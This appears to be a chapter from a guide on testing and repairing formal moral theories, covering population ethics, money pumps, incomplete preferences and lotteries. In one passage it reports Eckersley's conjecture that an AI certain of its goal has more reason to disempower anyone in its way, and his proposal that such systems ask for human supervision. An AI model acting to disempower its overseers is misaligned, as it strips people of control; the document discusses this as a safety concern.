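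A model's stated preferences also don't always affect what it does. Zhou and Ackerman gave their seven models writing tasks and promised that a winning entry would lead to a particular outcome. The judges didn't know which outcome had been promised. They preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to try hard, they preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

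## What to do when a test fails

A failed test shows that a theory conflicts with a requirement or a judgement, but it doesn't settle which one to change. Oregon's commission, for example, gave up its formula, while the physician David Eddy defended the method. Once the tester has ruled out wrong inputs and mistakes in the formulas, the author can choose among six repairs. Any of them can make the theory fail a test it used to pass, so the tester has to rerun the tests after a repair.

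### Accept the verdict

One option is to keep the theory and conclude that people's reaction to its verdict is mistaken. A classical utilitarian can say that Large, the population of 10,000 people at a welfare level of 0.25, is better than Small, the population of 100 people at a welfare level of 10. This response has some support, because people's judgements about large numbers are unreliable and can reverse when the question is reworded.

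The repair is more convincing if the author can explain the error. One explanation, from Derek Parfit's work, is that our moral ideas developed in small societies where nobody could affect more than a few people, so they serve us badly when a decision can affect millions. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that this history could be right but objects that nobody has filled in the details.

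Accepting one strange verdict usually means accepting stranger ones. *What if Ethics is Provably Self-Contradictory?*, a question on an online forum, discusses the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any thriving population and any number of terrible lives, some population made up of those terrible lives and enough barely good ones is better. Classical utilitarianism implies this too, because enough barely good lives can raise total welfare above that of any thriving population. The blogger Sam Atis, whose views prompted the question, accepts Transplant and the Repugnant Conclusion but is reluctant to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

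Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that building one of these conclusions into an AI system would be irresponsible while people remain so uncertain and divided about them. Accepting a strange conclusion in a seminar carries little risk, but a hospital's program would apply it to patients who never agreed to it.

If the author rejects an intuition that conflicts with the theory, they should write down why the intuition is wrong, so that the tester can apply the same explanation to the judgements the author still relies on. For example, if the author says that nobody can judge a case with 10,000 people in it, they can't use such a case against a rival theory.

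### Give up the requirement

The author can instead drop or weaken the requirement, which makes sense when an impossibility theorem shows that no theory can meet every requirement on the list.

One way to compare the drawbacks of dropping each condition is to check which violations leave an agent open to exploitation. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, but doesn't quite have one for continuity. By that measure continuity is the least harmful to drop, although dropping it allows strict priorities like the one that led to flooding an empty city. Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so a theory that drops completeness also loses those arguments.

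Sometimes a weaker requirement is enough. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, replaces transitivity with a condition that forbids a chain of "at least as good" comparisons from returning to its start if any step is strict. The triage rule that treats patients less than 5 points apart as equally urgent still fails, because it ties patients at 50 and 53, ties patients at 53 and 56, and ranks 56 over 50. If the rule instead left patients less than 5 points apart unranked, its only comparison among these three would be 56 over 50, and it would pass.

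This version also avoids the strict cycle that Gustafsson's card draws created from the ties. Plan 1 is still better than plan 2 if the card is red, but on the other colours neither plan is at least as good as the other, so plan 1 no longer dominates. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, explain that a dominant option has to be at least as good as the alternative in every case. If being "not worse" is enough, the dominance requirement produces cycles whenever some options are unranked.

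Bradley's condition doesn't help with Small, Mixed and Large, because the claims that Small is better than Large, Large is better than Mixed, and Mixed is at least as good as Small form a cycle with two strict steps. The tester should therefore rerun the solver to check that the conflict is gone, and then test whatever the old requirement guaranteed, such as verdicts that don't depend on the order of comparison.

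### Adjust the weights or add an exception

Many weights begin as guesses, as Sweeney's did, so changing them after a bad result can improve the theory. But it can also cause overfitting, where the theory matches the tested cases so closely that it fails on new ones.

Suppose an author wants a theory to rank Small above Large without ignoring total welfare. She tries several formulas and settles on this one:

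score = total welfare + 200 × average welfare

| Choice | Score of the thriving population | Score of the larger population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 10, or 10,000 at 0.25 | 3,000 | 2,550 |
| 100 people at 10, or 12,000 at 0.25 | 3,000 | 3,050 |
| 1,000 people at 10, or 100,000 at 0.25 | 12,000 | 25,050 |

She used the first case to set the weight, so the formula gives the verdict she wanted there. It fails in the second, where the larger population has grown by only a fifth. Eckersley warns of the same problem on a larger scale. A weighting of total and average welfare might seem sensible for today's population, but if technology allowed a much larger population, the average could stop making any difference.

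A theory with many weights can fit almost anything. Sweeney's calculator had 55 basic effects. Each verdict about a pair of options gives one equation for the gap between their totals, so 55 verdicts give 55 equations with 55 unknown weights. Unless some equations overlap, a solution exists even if the verdicts were chosen by coin toss. Some weights might be absurd, such as one that makes a death good, but the calculator would still match the verdict in every tested case.

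The tester should therefore hold back some judged cases before the author adjusts anything, preferably whole families of them, such as all the cases with very large populations, because randomly chosen cases tend to resemble the ones the author used. Delphi did well on randomly chosen held-back cases and still gave appalling answers to visitors. Once the author has seen a failure and adjusted the theory to fix it, that case can no longer serve as a test.

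Adding an exception can also create a cycle. Suppose the author goes back to ranking populations by total welfare and adds only the rule "Small is better than Large". The theory still ranks Large above Mixed and Mixed above Small, so the three rankings now form a cycle. Moving treatments by hand, as Oregon's commission did with some, can't create a cycle in a finished list, but it doesn't show where to rank the next new treatment. An exception is easier to defend if it refers to a feature on the author's list and applies wherever that feature appears. After adding an exception, the tester should count the cycles again and try the held-back cases.

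### Restrict the domain

An author can also limit the theory to the cases it handles well and leave the rest to people. *The train to crazy town* asks whether anyone can do this without being arbitrary. Atis compares utilitarian reasoning to a train line where each stop is a more absurd conclusion, and most people want to get off before the end. Atis worries that every stop follows from the same premise, that we should weigh everyone's experiences and preferences impartially, so there may be no principle that justifies accepting one conclusion and refusing the next.

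The essay relies on a 1996 argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except perhaps utility, and B's utility keeps increasing while nothing else changes. Either B eventually becomes better than A, however bad it is in other ways, or extra utility counts for less and less and B never catches up. In the first case, utility can outweigh every other value. In the second, scale eventually stops mattering.

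For B never to catch up, the value of each extra unit of utility has to shrink fast enough that the total stays below a ceiling. If the first unit counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, the value shrinks too slowly, because the total passes 10 after 12,367 units and keeps growing without limit. A theory with a ceiling is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

Cowen's argument assumes that the theory can compare any two options. The essay suggests giving up that assumption and using utilitarian reasoning only in contexts that suit it. Cowen took a similar view in an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, where he called the utilitarian part of our calculations "only a mid-scale theory". He thought it worked well for questions about rent control or tariffs, but not for how to live or for infinite ethics.

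MacAskill replied that we should be more ambitious in our moral reasoning. The essay argues in response that even the smartest AI couldn't remove the contradictions in population ethics, and could at most recommend which conclusion to accept. It grants that no principle determines exactly where to stop, but uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that people can have good reason to draw a line somewhere without good reason to draw it in one particular place.

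Readers of the essay disagreed about how to respond. One thought that any principle that guides most of our decisions leads to absurd conclusions if we take it seriously, so we must do without principles, accept the conclusions, or abandon our principles when the results get too strange. The author replied that no higher principle could tell us when to abandon the others, because it would face the same problem. Another reader thought that limited aggregation and similar views could avoid the absurd conclusions, but only by giving up transitivity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and probably by choosing arbitrary thresholds.

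An arbitrary line is less of a problem for a decision procedure than for a moral theory. Speed limits are arbitrary, but drivers can follow them because somebody set the number in advance. The essay's alternative, judging each context separately, is harder to test because it doesn't produce anything written down.

Handing cases to people also has drawbacks. A skipper with four people in the water can't wait for a committee, so the procedure needs a default for urgent cases. Eckersley adds that people who supervise an AI system often miss important ethical principles and may not question a decision-support tool enough. He also doubts that keeping AI systems small-scale is safe, since bureaucracies already make decisions in which the same values conflict.

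Besides checking cases on either side of the line, the tester should look for ways around it. For example, if the theory covers only choices that affect fewer than ten billion people, twelve choices that each affect a different billion would all be allowed, though together they affect twelve billion. The tester can also use Cowen's recipe, which starts with an obvious choice inside the domain and repeatedly adds tiny benefits to the worse option, to see whether the verdict becomes absurd before the case reaches the line.

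### Leave some options unranked

The author can also let the theory leave some pairs of options unranked, instead of excluding whole cases. Leaving two options unranked is different from calling them equally good. Two pots of ten dollar bills are equally good, so adding a dollar to one makes it better than the other. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If the egg and the album had been equally good, the extra dollar would have made the egg the better option.

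This repair is attractive because many moral choices seem to work the same way. A council might rank neither a new library nor a new clinic above the other, and still rank neither higher if the library were slightly bigger. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses a similar choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and distinguishes two explanations. Either the person's preferences are incomplete, or it is indeterminate which complete set of preferences the person has.

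The older worry is exploitation. Suppose the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then pays a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Her preferences allow both swaps, yet she ends up a dollar poorer, even if she knew about both offers from the start. Unlike somebody with cyclic preferences, though, she could have refused either swap without acting against any preference.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Because she gave up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. He shows that this policy protects her from every money pump of this kind. As long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, it never requires her to choose against a preference.

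Gustafsson objects that the policy gives her no reason to refuse the second swap, because the egg is no longer available and it shouldn't matter that she could have kept it. The objection seems weaker against a written moral theory, because whoever writes it can make its verdicts depend on what has already happened. A theory that requires a coin toss to allocate a kidney must also take the first toss into account to avoid requiring another.

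Petersen develops a similar rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent considers whole plans, keeps the acceptable ones, and excludes any that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan that was worse than another available plan, even under uncertainty.

Critics worry that such a rule gradually fills the gaps until the agent behaves as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water. He also proves that if the agent later meets options it hadn't thought of, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many gaps the rule can fill. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one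 reader replied that all the filling happens at the first step, when the agent picks its plan. This is a practical problem for a public rule, because two hospitals could follow the same rule, start on different plans, and treat similar patients differently for years.

### Unranked options and chance

A newer objection concerns lotteries. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who likes apples and oranges but can't rank every trade between them. She neither prefers trading two oranges for four apples to keeping what she has, nor the reverse. The same is true of trading two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades gives her an expected gain of one apple and one orange. She would like one more of each, so the toss looks better than no trade. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she gets a trade she doesn't prefer to keeping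 what she has.

Lederman calls the principle behind that last thought Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. He proves that, on natural assumptions about which trades are unranked, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence. He also builds a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

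Tarsney and colleagues apply the argument to ethics. Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are unranked, even if the artist's life is slightly better than it might have been. A fair coin decides the lives of two people:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed careers | first person artist, second person banker | first person banker, second person artist |
| Same career | both artists, with slightly better lives | both bankers |

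Under either lottery, each person has an even chance of being an artist or a banker. The second gives them a slightly better life as an artist, so it gives both of them better prospects. Tarsney and colleagues defend a principle called Personal Good, which implies that the second lottery is better overall. The principle applies only when every possible person has the same chance of existing under both lotteries. But an outcome with two artists seems unranked against one with an artist and a banker, and so does an outcome with two bankers. If so, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, and Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better.

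Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument for ranking everything, but they accept that a defender of unranked options could give up one of the two principles instead. Negative Dominance is the more natural one to give up. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) offers a counterexample involving a choice between two job packages. The first pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The second is decided by a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the first package, even if they can't rank it against either result of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance gives too much weight to the overall ranking of outcomes and too little to the salary and vacation that make them good.

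Tarsney and colleagues also suggest a weaker principle, which requires that some outcome of the better lottery beat some outcome of the other on every acceptable way of filling the gaps in the ranking. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, two improved artists beat one artist and one banker. If the banker's life is better, two bankers beat that pair, so the same-career lottery passes either way. This makes the objection less serious, but an author who leaves options unranked still has to state how the theory ranks lotteries over them. The tester should then check the theory by improving each unranked option slightly, offering a series of swaps, and tossing coins between unranked options.

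### Keep several objectives

Eckersley proposes that AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as medical decision support or autonomous weapons, should be uncertain about some comparisons, as careful people are, instead of having a single complete ranking as their objective. He conjectures, without proof, that this uncertainty would also make powerful systems safer, because an agent that is sure of its goal has more reason to disempower anyone who might get in the way.

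One version of the proposal leaves some options unranked. Eckersley proves that when an impossibility theorem rests on a cycle of comparisons, the system has to leave at least two of those comparisons undecided. For example, if Mixed is at least as good as Small and Large is better than Mixed, transitivity implies that Large is better than Small, so the system can't leave only that comparison undecided.

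The other version gives each comparison a probability. Suppose a system thinks three theories are equally likely to be right:

| Theory | Best | Second | Worst | Judgement it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Large | Mixed | Small | Small is better than Large |
| Average utilitarianism | Small | Large | Mixed | Mixed is at least as good as Small |
| Lexical Totalism, if only thriving lives contain higher goods | Mixed | Small | Large | Large is better than Mixed |

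Each judgement has a 2/3 chance of being right, and Eckersley proves that no system can do better on every judgement at once. Every complete ranking rejects at least one judgement in a cycle, so the judgements' probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n judgements, at least one must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong.

The uncertainty doesn't remove the conflict, because the system still has to act. If it picks whichever of two options is more likely to be better, it chooses Small over Large, Large over Mixed and Mixed over Small, which is a cycle. If the three theories share a scale, it could instead average the values they assign to each population. But that produces a single complete ranking, so the impossibility theorem still applies. *The train to crazy town* adds that a theory assigning very large values can then dominate the average,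 so the system follows utilitarianism whenever enough people are involved.

Eckersley accepts part of this objection. He says that the theorems still apply to a system that learns its objective from people if the result is a complete ranking, and that acting on probabilities will sometimes violate the judgements. But he argues that a system choosing at random among well-supported options won't always sacrifice the same value. If the system draws a theory separately for each pair, its three answers form a cycle a third of the time. If it draws one theory and keeps it, it avoids cycles but rejects the same judgement every time.

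He also suggests that the system ask for supervision unless the most likely option leads by some margin. In the example, one option in each pair leads by 1/3, so the system follows the cycle if the required margin is smaller than that and asks a person every time if it is larger. The tester should run the tests for cycles and dominance on the whole procedure, including the rule for acting under uncertainty.

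### One failure, two repairs

Suppose an author starts with classical utilitarianism but can't accept its ranking of Large above Small. She first adjusts the theory so that a life adds value only if its welfare is above 1. Small now scores 100 × 9 = 900, and Large scores 10,000 × −0.75 = −7,500. The theory still ranks populations by a single score, so its rankings have no cycles. But like other critical-level theories, it fails the test for the Sadistic Conclusion, since it ranks adding one person at −10 above adding 100 people at 0.5.

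She then tries leaving some options unranked. She allows every level from 0 to 1, instead of fixing the level at 1, and ranks one option above another only if it scores higher at every level. She only needs to check levels 0 and 1, because the gap between two options' scores changes at a constant rate as the level rises.

| Options | Scores at level 0 | Scores at level 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
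| Small, or Large | 1,000 and 2,500 | 900 and −7,500 | unranked |
| Add 100 people at 0.5, or one at −10 | 50 and −10 | −50 and −11 | unranked |

The theory no longer ranks Large above Small, or the miserable life above the good ones. It doesn't rank Small above Large either, so she needs a rule for choosing between them. She also needs something like Thornley's policy, because without it the theory would allow an agent to exchange Small for Mixed, and then Mixed for 100 people at 9.9, which is worse than Small.

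The new theory then fails the test with coin tosses. Suppose two children might be born, and a fair coin decides what happens:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| One child | only the first child exists, at 0.5 | only the second child exists, at 0.5 |
| Both or neither | both exist, the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.5 | neither exists |

Each child has an even chance of existing under either lottery. The second lottery gives the first child a better life and leaves the second child's prospects unchanged, so the second lottery is better by Personal Good. One child at 0.5 scores 0.5 at level 0 and −0.5 at level 1. Both children together score 1.1 and −0.9, and no children score 0 at both levels. Compared with one child at 0.5, each outcome of the second lottery scores higher at one level and lower at the other, so neither outcome is better. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery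 therefore isn't better.

If the author ranks lotteries by their expected score at every level, the second lottery scores 0.05 higher each time and the theory violates Negative Dominance. If she leaves the two lotteries unranked, the theory violates Personal Good.
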